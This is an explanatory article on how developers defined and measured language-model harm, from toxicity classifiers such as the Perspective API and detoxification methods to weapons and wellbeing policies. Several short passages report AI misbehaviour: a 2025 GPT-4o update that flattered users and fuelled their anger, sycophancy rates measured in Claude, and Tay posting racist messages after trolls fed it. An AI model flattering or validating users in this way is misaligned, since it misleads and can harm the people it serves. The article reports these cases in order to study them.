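# From toxicity filtering to catastrophic-hazard policies in language model safety

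## What does it mean for a language model to be harmless?

Harmlessness is one of the requirements developers set for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A harmless assistant avoids causing harm or helping anyone else cause it. Each developer decides what counts as harm, and those decisions changed a great deal between 2016 and 2026. The first efforts aimed to stop models from producing insults and slurs. Company policies later concentrated on preventing help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, and from 2025 developers again included psychological harm to users in their rules.

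### How developers build and train a model

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Developers train it in two main stages. During pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and becomes a "base model" with broad knowledge. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and nothing in pretraining makes it polite, so if the text is a quarrel, the most likely continuation may be more quarreling. Fine-tuning then trains the base model on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as example answers written by people, so that it behaves like an assistant.

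Much of the fine-tuning for harmlessness uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this. Paid workers talked with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. A second model, called a preference model, learned from these choices to predict which answers people would favour. It then scored the assistant's answers, and training used the scores as rewards to make high-scoring answers more frequent.

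A classifier takes a piece of text and returns a label or a score, such as the probability that people would call the text toxic. Developers use classifiers to remove pages from the training data, to grade a model's answers in a test, and to block a message before it reaches the model or the user.

### From a definition to a trained model

"Harmless" is too vague a word to train on, so people first have to define harm and turn that definition into a measurement. Training or filtering then reduces the measured quantity.

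Social scientists have dealt with the first two steps for decades, since concepts such as ideology and democracy are just as vague. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow their method and work through an example, measuring text that demeans social groups. The researcher first picks the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then lists linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Human annotators or a classifier then count how often each pattern occurs in a model's output, and the sum is the score. Because of these choices, the score leaves out insults to groups that aren't on the list, such as religious minorities. It also leaves out any common slur that fits none of the patterns, a gap that Wallach and colleagues imagine a colleague pointing out.

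Training a model to lower this score improves its behaviour on the listed patterns for the listed groups. Nobody measures other harmful behaviour, and the training does not aim to reduce it, though some of it may decrease anyway. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, steered a model with 14 invented conversations that showed a well-behaved assistant. None of the conversations contained a refusal to help with something dangerous, yet the model often avoided harmful behaviour. Developers may see a similar benefit, but they cannot know its size without measuring it.

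Definitions also differ in how specific they are. Askell and colleagues, whose paper made "helpful, honest and harmless" a goal for assistants, wrote that a harmless system should not be offensive or discriminatory, should politely refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and should take care with sensitive or consequential advice. They added that judgements of harm vary across people and cultures, and that whoever deploys a system is responsible for the definition. A year later, Bai and colleagues mostly let their workers interpret "harmless" as they saw fit, so the workers' combined judgements became the working definition of harm for that model. The workers tried to get the model to help with a harmful goal, such as a bank robbery, or to produce toxic language, and marked the worse of each pair of answers.

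The measurement can also unintentionally diverge from the definition. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a writer who reports launching some experiments with a bug, then adds in a second sentence that they should all be killed. Someone who reads both sentences understands that the writer wants to stop the experiments, but a classifier that receives only the second would probably score it as toxic.

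A definition of harmlessness does little if no one measures whether a model meets it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company's written rules already discouraged sycophancy. But according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), no test before release tracked it, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the measurements it had looked good. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

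### The insulting joke and the polite request

A language model does harm if it complies with a request for a joke that insults an ethnic group, or with a polite request for bomb-making instructions. The joke is offensive content, which is harmful because of what it expresses, while the instructions are dangerous content, which is harmful because of what it helps someone do. The instructions can read like a page from a chemistry textbook and contain no rude words.

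Rauh and colleagues distinguish harms by who suffers them. A text can hurt the people it describes, the people who read it, or a person in whose name the model appears to write. It can also hurt society at large without mentioning anyone. Their example is the use of a language model for weapons research, where the weapon's victims may never have seen the text.

A filter for rude words may catch an offensive joke, but it is very unlikely to catch instructions for building a bomb. The crudest filter is a list of banned words. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) compared such a list with two trained classifiers on 500 examples from conversations with chatbots. The examples the list flagged were more often unsafe than those either classifier flagged, but the list missed more unsafe examples than either classifier.

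Trained classifiers find more insults but can still miss dangerous help. For *SimpleSafetyTests*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) wrote 100 blunt requests that almost any assistant ought to refuse, about suicide and self-harm, physical harm, illegal items, fraud and child abuse. They put the requests to 15 models, with and without an instruction to be careful, and had trained annotators label all 3,000 answers. About 20 per cent were unsafe. The team then checked whether automatic filters could reproduce the labels. The filters included the Perspective API, a widely used service that scores text for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. It recognised 18 per cent of the unsafe answers overall, but only 1 per cent of those about illegal items and none of those about physical harm.

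Perspective classified 72 per cent of the answers in this test correctly. Four in five answers were safe, so a filter that approved everything would have scored about 80 per cent. GPT-4, given a short instruction to judge whether an answer was unsafe, reached 89 per cent. Perspective's makers built it to help people moderate online comments, and these results don't make it a bad tool for that purpose. A calm explanation of how to hurt someone does not drive readers out of a comment section.

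Perspective may also miss an insulting joke. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) examined comments on which Perspective and human raters disagreed. Of the comments that Perspective scored high but people found little wrong with, 82 per cent merely contained swearing. The largest group of comments that people objected to but Perspective scored low, 39 per cent, attacked people's identity, some in quite civil language. A joke that relies on innuendo could be missed in the same way. In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), a study of harmful pages in training data, Perspective detected only 51 per cent of the toxic material in the test set.

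The distinction between toxicity and harm seems to matter even when a safety classifier uses a broader definition. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) compared Perspective, a toxicity classifier, with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that looks for several kinds of unsafe content, on English text from many models. Their scores were strongly correlated (0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but Perspective was better at detecting explicit abuse and hate speech, while Llama Guard caught subtler unsafe answers and harms other than toxicity. The correlation may overstate how much the two classifiers overlap, because the test prompts came from web pages and not from people asking an assistant for dangerous help.

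Researchers still define "harmful" differently. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safer Generative Language Models*, found no consensus on the word's meaning. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Safety*, put toxicity and weapons in separate branches of their survey, "value misalignment" and "misuse". *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) divides harmful content into toxic content, harassment, offensive language and bias, none of which covers a polite request for bomb-making instructions. A working definition in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) includes dangerous advice, toxic content, privacy violations and manipulation. A model could do very well under the 2025 definition and badly under the 2026 one, so readers can learn little from a claim that a system is harmless unless they know the definition and test behind it.

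### Harm without rude words or forbidden information

A third kind of harm, wellbeing harm, is damage to a user's mental health or relationships through conversation with a model. For example, a lonely user might tell the assistant every evening that it is better company than any friend, and the assistant might warmly agree. The user may be withdrawing from other people, even though the conversations contain nothing offensive and no information that anyone would want to suppress.

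OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company handles such cases. Much like the three steps above, OpenAI defines the problem, measures it, checks the definitions with outside experts, changes the model, and measures again. The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Its standard safety tests had long included suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI added emotional reliance only with this announcement, in October 2025.

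A single topic, such as suicide, can also involve more than one of the three kinds of harm. A user who asks for a method is asking for dangerous content, which Vidgen and colleagues tested for. An assistant that gives no method but agrees that life is hopeless does harm of the third kind.

Wellbeing harm is harder to measure than the other two, partly because the evidence is often spread across messages. A filter that reads one message at a time will miss warning signs that emerge gradually, within one conversation or across several, and OpenAI has since described changes meant to help ChatGPT notice them. Experts also disagree about what a good answer looks like. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI, their agreement ranged from 71 to 77 per cent, whereas the three annotators of *SimpleSafetyTests* were unanimous on 92 per cent of answers. The figures were calculated differently,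 and Vidgen and colleagues deliberately chose clear-cut requests, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if wellbeing harm is harder to judge.

Anthropic has used a classifier to measure sycophancy in Claude, checking, among other things, whether it is willing to push back and whether its praise is in proportion to the merit of an idea. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's description of this work in May 2026. The classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations where people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25 per cent for conversations about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality.

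### The periods in outline

Developers took up these kinds of harm at different times. Deng and colleagues name toxic and unfair content as the field's first concern, and *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) dates the debut of the Perspective API to February 2017. The table lists what followed in rough order.

| Years | Main concern | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | Offensive content | Toxicity classifiers and methods for making models less toxic |
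| 2019–2021 | Disinformation | Studies of whether models could write covert propaganda |
| 2021–2022 | A wide range of harms | Ordered lists of possible harms, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave |
| 2023 onwards | Dangerous content, above all weapons and cyberattacks | Frontier safety frameworks, which tie a company's safeguards to the dangerous abilities its models reach |
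| 2025 onwards | Wellbeing harm, alongside weapons and cyberattacks | Tests for emotional reliance, delusions and sycophancy |

The periods overlap, and the dates mark when each concern received the most attention. Askell and colleagues included bombs in their 2021 definition, well before the companies wrote policies about weapons. Toxicity research continued long after toxicity had stopped being the main concern. In 2024, *PolygloToxicityPrompts* tested 62 models for toxicity using prompts in 17 languages.

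## Why did the first safety work target offensive language?

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that answered people on Twitter in the style of a 19-year-old American woman. The company took it offline about 16 hours and 96,000 tweets later because it had been posting racist and sexist messages.

Microsoft had trained Tay on public data and wanted it to keep learning. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that the bot would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to adapt its speech to each person. Some users fed it inflammatory phrases. Many of the worst tweets repeated what a user had told Tay to say, though Microsoft never made clear whether it had built in that function or Tay had learned it. Tay generated other tweets itself, such as answering "It was made up" when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened.

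In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a company spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the bot's commenting skills. Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised two days after the launch, and the company promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Trolls played a large part, but Microsoft had foreseen some of the danger. It had prepared canned answers on sensitive subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, but it covered far too few of them. An earlier Microsoft bot in China, Xiaoice, had held more than 40 million conversations apparently without a major incident, which may be why the company expected Tay to do better on Twitter.

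Developers could learn from Tay that some people will try to make a public chatbot say vile things, and that its makers have to keep it from saying them. It's hard to tell how much Tay changed work at other companies, though OpenAI still used it as an example in a 2019 report. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it had greatly influenced his own company's approach to AI.

The lesson from Tay didn't cover harm that happens without trolls, such as a model trained on quarrels, which may insult even a polite user. It didn't cover dangerous content either, because Microsoft had built Tay for banter and there was little reason to fear that it would help someone make a weapon. Tay also ran for only 16 hours, which was too short to show what months of conversation with a bot that adapts to its user might do to a lonely person.

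### A tool for comment sections

Developers who want to keep insults out of a chatbot's output need software that recognises them. News sites needed such software earlier, to moderate their readers' comments. According to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the post that launched the Perspective API in February 2017, moderators at the New York Times read about 11,000 comments a day before publication, so the newspaper could open comments on only about a tenth of its articles. Many other sites had closed their comment sections altogether. In a survey cited in the post, 72 per cent of American internet users had witnessed harassment online and nearly half had experienced it.

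Perspective came from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats such as harassment and censorship. It was part of Conversation AI, a project on recognising abusive language that Jigsaw started in September 2016, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Google AI spot and stop hate speech online?* Jigsaw offered it as an API, an interface that let other companies' software submit a comment and get back a score.

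*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) connects the tool's success with its timing. Perspective launched after several high-profile harassment campaigns, while extremists were organising online and governments were losing patience with the platforms. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, passed a few months after the launch, required platforms to remove clearly illegal content. The law came too late to explain why Jigsaw built the tool, but it gave platforms a reason to want automated moderation. Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day by February 2021.

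### From a comment to a score

Perspective's scores are based on human judgments of toxicity. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an early Jigsaw classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) presents a later, larger public dataset, for which raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". A neural network learns from such examples which wording tends to go with which label. It can then score new text from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text that more closely resembles comments people found toxic.

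Google let publishers decide which scores were too high and what to do about them. They could hold a high-scoring comment for a moderator, warn the writer before posting, or let readers sort comments by score. A plug-in from The Coral Project, which makes comment software, rejected comments scoring above 0.8 by default. Researchers who test language models often use a lower threshold. For example, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) counted every text above 0.5 as toxic. A sentence that scores 0.6 could therefore be allowed under a news article but counted as toxic in a study.

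A comment that Jigsaw's system scores at 0.8 can have much less than an 80 per cent chance of being toxic. According to Jigsaw's documentation, as reported by Hartmann and colleagues, the company normalised its scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic. The share is much lower in real forums, and was 8 per cent among the 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues released. If a score of 0.8 is exactly right for the half-toxic collection, a comment with that score is four times as likely to be toxic as not in that collection. With 8 toxic comments for every 92 others, the odds fall to 4 × 8/92, or about 0.35 to 1, which is a chance of about 26 per cent.

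### The sentence "I am a gay man"

Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that named certain groups, including "I am a gay man". In September 2017, the news article *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) described a test by the website Engadget in which "I am a gay black woman" received a toxicity score of 87 per cent, while "I am a man" scored very low.

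Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw traced the problem to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. Since roughly one comment in ten was toxic, more than half of the comments containing the word must have been toxic, and the classifier had learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. The team added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms. As a control, they trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen passages. The original classifier wrongly flagged harmless sentences more often for some terms than for others. Adding the targeted passages reduced these differences by 29 per cent, while adding the random ones slightly increased them. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

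Borkan and colleagues later compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which included this repair. They measured how often a harmless sentence containing a given term scored lower than a toxic sentence without it. For "homosexual", this rose from 43 per cent, which is worse than chance, to 91 per cent. For "gay", it rose from 57 to 84 per cent. These tests used short artificial sentences. On real comments, the sixth model improved mainly on short ones, and it did not improve on comments about Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no extra examples.

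So the repair worked on the cases Jigsaw targeted, but not much beyond them. Still, the company had published its own failure, released the data and run a public competition to find better methods. Hartmann and colleagues call this openness rare among commercial providers, and concede that it makes Perspective look worse than its closed competitors, whose faults outsiders cannot document.

### What the raters judged

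Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers tested it against other classifiers in 83 of them and used it as a measuring instrument in another 140: 50 on online discussion, 29 on filtering training data and 61 on evaluating language models. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective was never fit for such a central role.

One reason is that the public definition of toxicity differed from the instructions to the raters. The definition required a toxic comment to be rude or unreasonable *and* likely to drive people away, but the instructions let raters apply the label if *either* was true. A rater could therefore mark a crude joke between friends as toxic even though it would drive nobody away, and the classifier learned from the raters' labels. The link between toxicity and leaving is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment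 in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of each text, with no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. Friendly teasing and a stranger's attack therefore get the same score if the words are the same. Hartmann and colleagues write that this design typically harms people who reclaim a slur for their own group and people who answer hate speech by condemning it. More context might not have helped at the time. In a 2020 study listed on Jigsaw's *Research* page, seeing the earlier conversation changed a significant share of human judgements but did not seem to make classifiers more accurate.

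### New scores for the same text

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain Perspective now and then, since slurs change and fixing how it handled identity terms required a new model. But users could not stay on an old version, and Jigsaw told them it could not announce every update.

Pozzobon and colleagues measured how this affected research. In February 2023 they used Perspective to rescore the unchanged text of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test language models. The published scores dated from before September 2020. They report that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 per cent, although their own counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46 per cent. Another 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic.

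They also rescored text from 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark that was only about six months old, and 24 places in the toxicity ranking changed. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th to 23rd, although its share of toxic outputs had fallen only from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent. The least toxic models hardly changed rank. Comparisons between papers are a bigger problem, because a team that scores its new method today and copies a rival's result from an old paper may credit its method with an improvement that came from Perspective's retraining.

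Researchers can still avoid that mistake by scoring everything again, but only until Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw explains that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It offers no help with moving to another service. The explanation is plausible, since Discourse, which makes discussion software, was already pointing users to a feature that has a general language model do the same job, in the support forum thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*. To preserve some basis for comparison, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts and asked Jigsaw to publish its old models and rating instructions.

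### How a free score shaped the idea of harm

Perspective was free, scored a text in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. It could check 100,000 model outputs in hours. Paying people to read that many is slow and expensive, and Pozzobon and colleagues warn that it can do the readers lasting psychological harm. Lucy Vasserman, who leads engineering at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used the test that combines RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective, and she called it the standard way to evaluate toxicity in language models.

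Developers who used Perspective adopted a ready-made measure of toxicity, along with a definition written for comment sections. A team could report that its model's toxicity had fallen by some percentage and compare the figure with other teams' results. It had no equally easy way to measure dangerous instructions or a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, so progress on those would have been much harder to show. Hartmann and colleagues found papers in which researchers asked about the safety of language models in general but used a toxicity score to measure it, without mentioning that the two differ.

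Using one tool for several jobs also hid its mistakes. Some developers removed training text that Perspective scored as toxic, then used Perspective to grade the finished model. If the filter wrongly removed harmless writing by gay people, the model would learn less about them, and the test wouldn't show this.

It is unclear how much Perspective contributed to the early focus on offensive language. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their account of how the field became locked in relies on qualitative evidence and their literature search. Developers would probably have started with insults anyway, because the chatbots of 2016 could offend people but could do little to help anyone build a weapon. Perspective's free toxicity score probably mattered more later, when models had become more capable and toxicity was still the easiest harm to measure.

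## How was toxicity measured and reduced, and at what cost?

Once researchers had a free toxicity score, they could measure how often a language model produces toxic text and try to lower that rate, which is called detoxifying the model. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a collection of sentence openings that became a standard test, and compared several ways of detoxifying a model.

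### Twenty-five continuations

Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. A model continued each prompt 25 times, writing at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time, and Perspective scored the continuations.

Two numbers summarise the scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. On the roughly 77,000 non-toxic prompts, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, had a toxicity probability of 0.48, and GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, had 0.50. Their expected maximum toxicity was also nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.52.

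GPT-2's score of 0.48 is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic, not the share of all continuations that are toxic. Suppose that each continuation independently has a 2.6 per cent chance of being toxic. The chance that all 25 are harmless is then 0.974^25, or about 0.52, which leaves a chance of about 0.48 that at least one is toxic. Only about one in 38 continuations from this model would be toxic. With 100 continuations per prompt, the same model would have scored 0.93.

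Some prompts are more likely than others to draw a toxic continuation. Some harmless-looking ones, such as those that contain an opening quotation mark or end in "full of", led every model in the study to write something highly toxic. When toxic continuations cluster on certain prompts, the average rate has to be higher than 2.6 per cent to produce a score of 0.48. Consistent with this, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, drew one continuation per prompt from GPT-2 and found that about 4.2 per cent of those from non-toxic prompts scored as toxic. Spread evenly over all prompts, that rate would give a toxicity probability of 0.66. The comparison is rough because they used only some of the prompts and a much later version of Perspective.

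The main measure of toxicity in the HELM benchmark is easier to interpret. It is the share of all continuations that score as toxic, which Pozzobon and colleagues call the toxic fraction. The worst of many continuations is also worth measuring, because a product with millions of users produces so much text that even a rare insult will reach somebody. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google model, reports that even prompts of low toxicity are very likely to produce some continuation that most people would judge toxic. The Google team gave empty continuations a score of zero because an empty answer could represent a chatbot refusing to respond, so a model that never wrote anything would have had a perfect score.

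The prompts are also unusually likely to lead to toxic text. Half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more, but only about 22,000 of the prompts did, so at least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must be the harmless first halves of toxic sentences. Gehman and colleagues oversampled toxic sentences because they are rare online. This makes the test useful for comparing models but a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would see toxic text.

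### More training, or fewer words

Gehman and colleagues suspected that the models picked up toxicity from their training data. Perspective classified 4.3 per cent of the documents in GPT-2's training data as toxic. At least 40,000 of the roughly eight million documents had been shared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had restricted access to.

One remedy was to continue GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents with very low toxicity scores, which shifted its predictions towards the wording of those documents. Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23, meaning the model still wrote something toxic for almost a quarter of them. Using toxic documents instead raised the probability to 0.77.

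Blocking a list of words took much less computation but also reduced toxicity much less. The team set the probability of every word on a public list of slurs and swear words to zero, so GPT-2 could never choose one. Toxicity probability fell only to 0.43, presumably because a model can write a threat or an insult with ordinary words.

### Steering the model as it writes

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, developed a method, PPLM, that needs no further training of the language model. While a model writes, it stores a numerical record of the text so far, and its next prediction depends on that record. PPLM changes the record before each new token:

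1. A small toxicity classifier takes the model's internal numbers and estimates the probability that the text is non-toxic.
2. PPLM calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the record would raise that probability fastest.
3. It moves the record a short way in that direction and repeats the calculation, usually 3 to 10 times.
4. The model predicts the next token from the altered record.

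Each repetition applies the update ΔH ← ΔH + α·g/‖g‖^γ, where H is the record, ΔH is the total change to it so far, g is the gradient, α sets the step size and γ controls how much the gradient's length matters. On its own, this procedure soon produces unnatural text that satisfies the classifier. PPLM therefore also penalises predictions that stray far from the original model's, and blends the old and new probabilities before it picks a token.

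Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on nonsense strings designed to make GPT-2 write racist text. PPLM cut the share of toxic outputs from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent. Results were less consistent when the prompt was just the name of a group. Toxic outputs fell from 10 to 6 per cent for "Asians" and from 12 to 4 per cent for "Jews", but rose from 8 to 10 per cent for "Blacks". A rise that small may be due to chance.

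Gehman and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 0.17 for PPLM, the lowest of the methods they tried. However, PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2, so they drew only 10 continuations per prompt rather than 25. If every prompt carried the same risk, drawing 25 would raise the probability to 1 − 0.83^2.5, or about 0.37. The increase would be smaller if the risk were concentrated in some prompts. The comparable figure is therefore between 0.17 and 0.37, so PPLM may have been no better than further training, which scored 0.23.

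Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered the model's output with two additional language models. They fine-tuned both on comments from a public Jigsaw dataset. The "expert" learned from about 1.4 million comments that no rater had marked as toxic, and the "anti-expert" from about 160,000 that at least half the raters had. At each step, the base model and both helpers give every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1. DExperts combines the logits first:

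P̃ = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z stands for the base model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's, and α sets the steering strength. The formula is equivalent to multiplying each token's original probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. If the anti-expert gives a token twice the probability that the expert does, setting α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used, divides the token's original probability by four before rescaling.

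The DExperts paper gives the example of the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The anti-expert assigns a higher probability to "her" than to "his" as the next word, so DExperts makes "her" less likely, even though neither word would be on a list of banned words.

DExperts reduced the toxicity probability of a larger version of GPT-2 from 0.520 to 0.128. It worked about as well on a small version of GPT-3, although OpenAI's interface revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Human raters found the steered text as fluent as GPT-2's, but judged it less toxic only 10 per cent more often than they judged it more toxic. The human and automatic results are compatible because the raters compared single continuations, most of which would be harmless from either model, while the automatic figure depends on the most toxic of 25.

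DExperts also has to run three models instead of one. Surana and colleagues measured about 2 seconds per continuation, ten times as long as for GPT-2 alone. They then tried prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that express stereotypes without slurs or swearing. The share of continuations below the toxicity threshold fell from 100 per cent on ordinary prompts to 98.5 per cent on these. They interpret this as brittleness, but the drop is small and they had also allowed longer continuations. Perspective scored both tests and often misses politely worded hate, so the true result on ToxiGen may well be worse.

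### Filtering the data and the answers

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, intervened earlier in the process by filtering the training data. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on a large collection of web pages. They then trained new versions, each time removing every page that scored above a set limit on Perspective: 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These limits are much stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 recommended for moderating comments. The strictest filter left 22 per cent of the pages.

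They also filtered out toxic samples after the model generated them. For each answer, the model produced up to four candidates, stopping as soon as a separate classifier gave one a toxicity score below 0.01. If none passed, the system returned the candidate with the lowest score. This method needs no access to the model's internals, and its main drawback is the extra text the model has to generate.

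The table shows toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts before and after each method.

| Method | Base model | Before | After | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | GPT-2, small | 0.48 | 0.43 | Gehman and colleagues |
| Further training on non-toxic text | GPT-2, small | 0.48 | 0.23 | Gehman and colleagues |
| Further training on non-toxic text | GPT-2, large | 0.52 | 0.36 | Liu and colleagues |
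| PPLM | GPT-2, small | 0.48 | 0.17 (10 continuations) | Gehman and colleagues |
| PPLM | GPT-2, large | 0.52 | 0.52 | Liu and colleagues |
| PPLM | DeepMind model | 0.44 | 0.25 | Welbl and colleagues |
| DExperts | GPT-2, large | 0.52 | 0.13 | Liu and colleagues |
| Strictest data filter | DeepMind model | 0.44 | 0.17 | Welbl and colleagues |
| Rejection of toxic samples | DeepMind model | 0.44 | 0.05 | Welbl and colleagues |
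| Data filter, rejection and PPLM | DeepMind model | 0.44 | 0.01 | Welbl and colleagues |

Rejection was the most effective single method, and combining three methods lowered the figure to 0.01. Welbl and colleagues describe this as a 17-fold improvement on the best earlier result, PPLM's 0.17. The ranking of the other methods is much less certain. PPLM nearly halved toxicity in one study and had almost no effect in another, which suggests that the base model, the classifier and the settings matter a lot. Perspective's retraining also affects such comparisons. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published output of UDDIA, a method from 2022, its expected maximum toxicity dropped from 0.33 to 0.24 although the text had not changed.

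### What human raters made of the worst scores

A toxicity probability of 0.01 leaves little room for improvement, so Welbl and colleagues asked people to check what the automatic scores meant. They collected 300 samples from each version of the model, choosing many with high scores, and at least three people rated each one. Most raters said the work affected their wellbeing more than similar tasks without toxic text.

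The raters agreed that detoxification had worked, generally giving lower average toxicity ratings to versions with lower average Perspective scores. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the text that Perspective rated as very likely toxic to be harmless. High-scoring text included a description of a Belgian-style ale (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95).

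Detoxifying a model can raise the share of a classifier's flags that are mistakes. If a model writes 10,000 continuations, 100 of them toxic, and a classifier flags those 100 plus 20 harmless ones, one flag in six is a mistake. If detoxification then removes 95 of the toxic continuations and none of the harmless ones, 25 flags remain and 20 of them are mistakes. Further training to reduce the number of flags would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless text.

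The mistakes were also unevenly distributed. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1 per cent of the original model's flagged continuations and 30.2 per cent of those from the model with the strictest data filter. One member of the team read 50 such continuations and judged about a third toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear.

### Whose language the models lost

Data filtering made the model worse in general. Welbl and colleagues found that with the strictest filter, the model's loss (which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text) was about the same as that of an unfiltered model less than a third its size. Its accuracy on a test of predicting words from long passages fell from 50.1 to 34.9 per cent. Raters noticed little difference in grammar or clarity, so a developer who only read samples could have missed the decline.

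The decline was greater for some subjects and dialects than others. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, but after filtering it did worse on those about women. The original model was also better at predicting sentences about Hispanic Americans than about European Americans, but filtering harmed its performance on them more than on sentences about any other ethnic group tested. Filtering also reduced its ability to predict tweets in African American English more than tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. The original model was already weaker on African American English, which made up 0.07 per cent of the pages in its training data.

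Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with other methods. They detoxified a medium-sized GPT-2 by further training, PPLM, rejection of toxic samples, and GeDi, which steers a model with a smaller one much as DExperts does. They measured perplexity, which is derived from loss and also rises as predictions get worse. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. GeDi, at the strongest setting tested, raised that ratio to almost 400.

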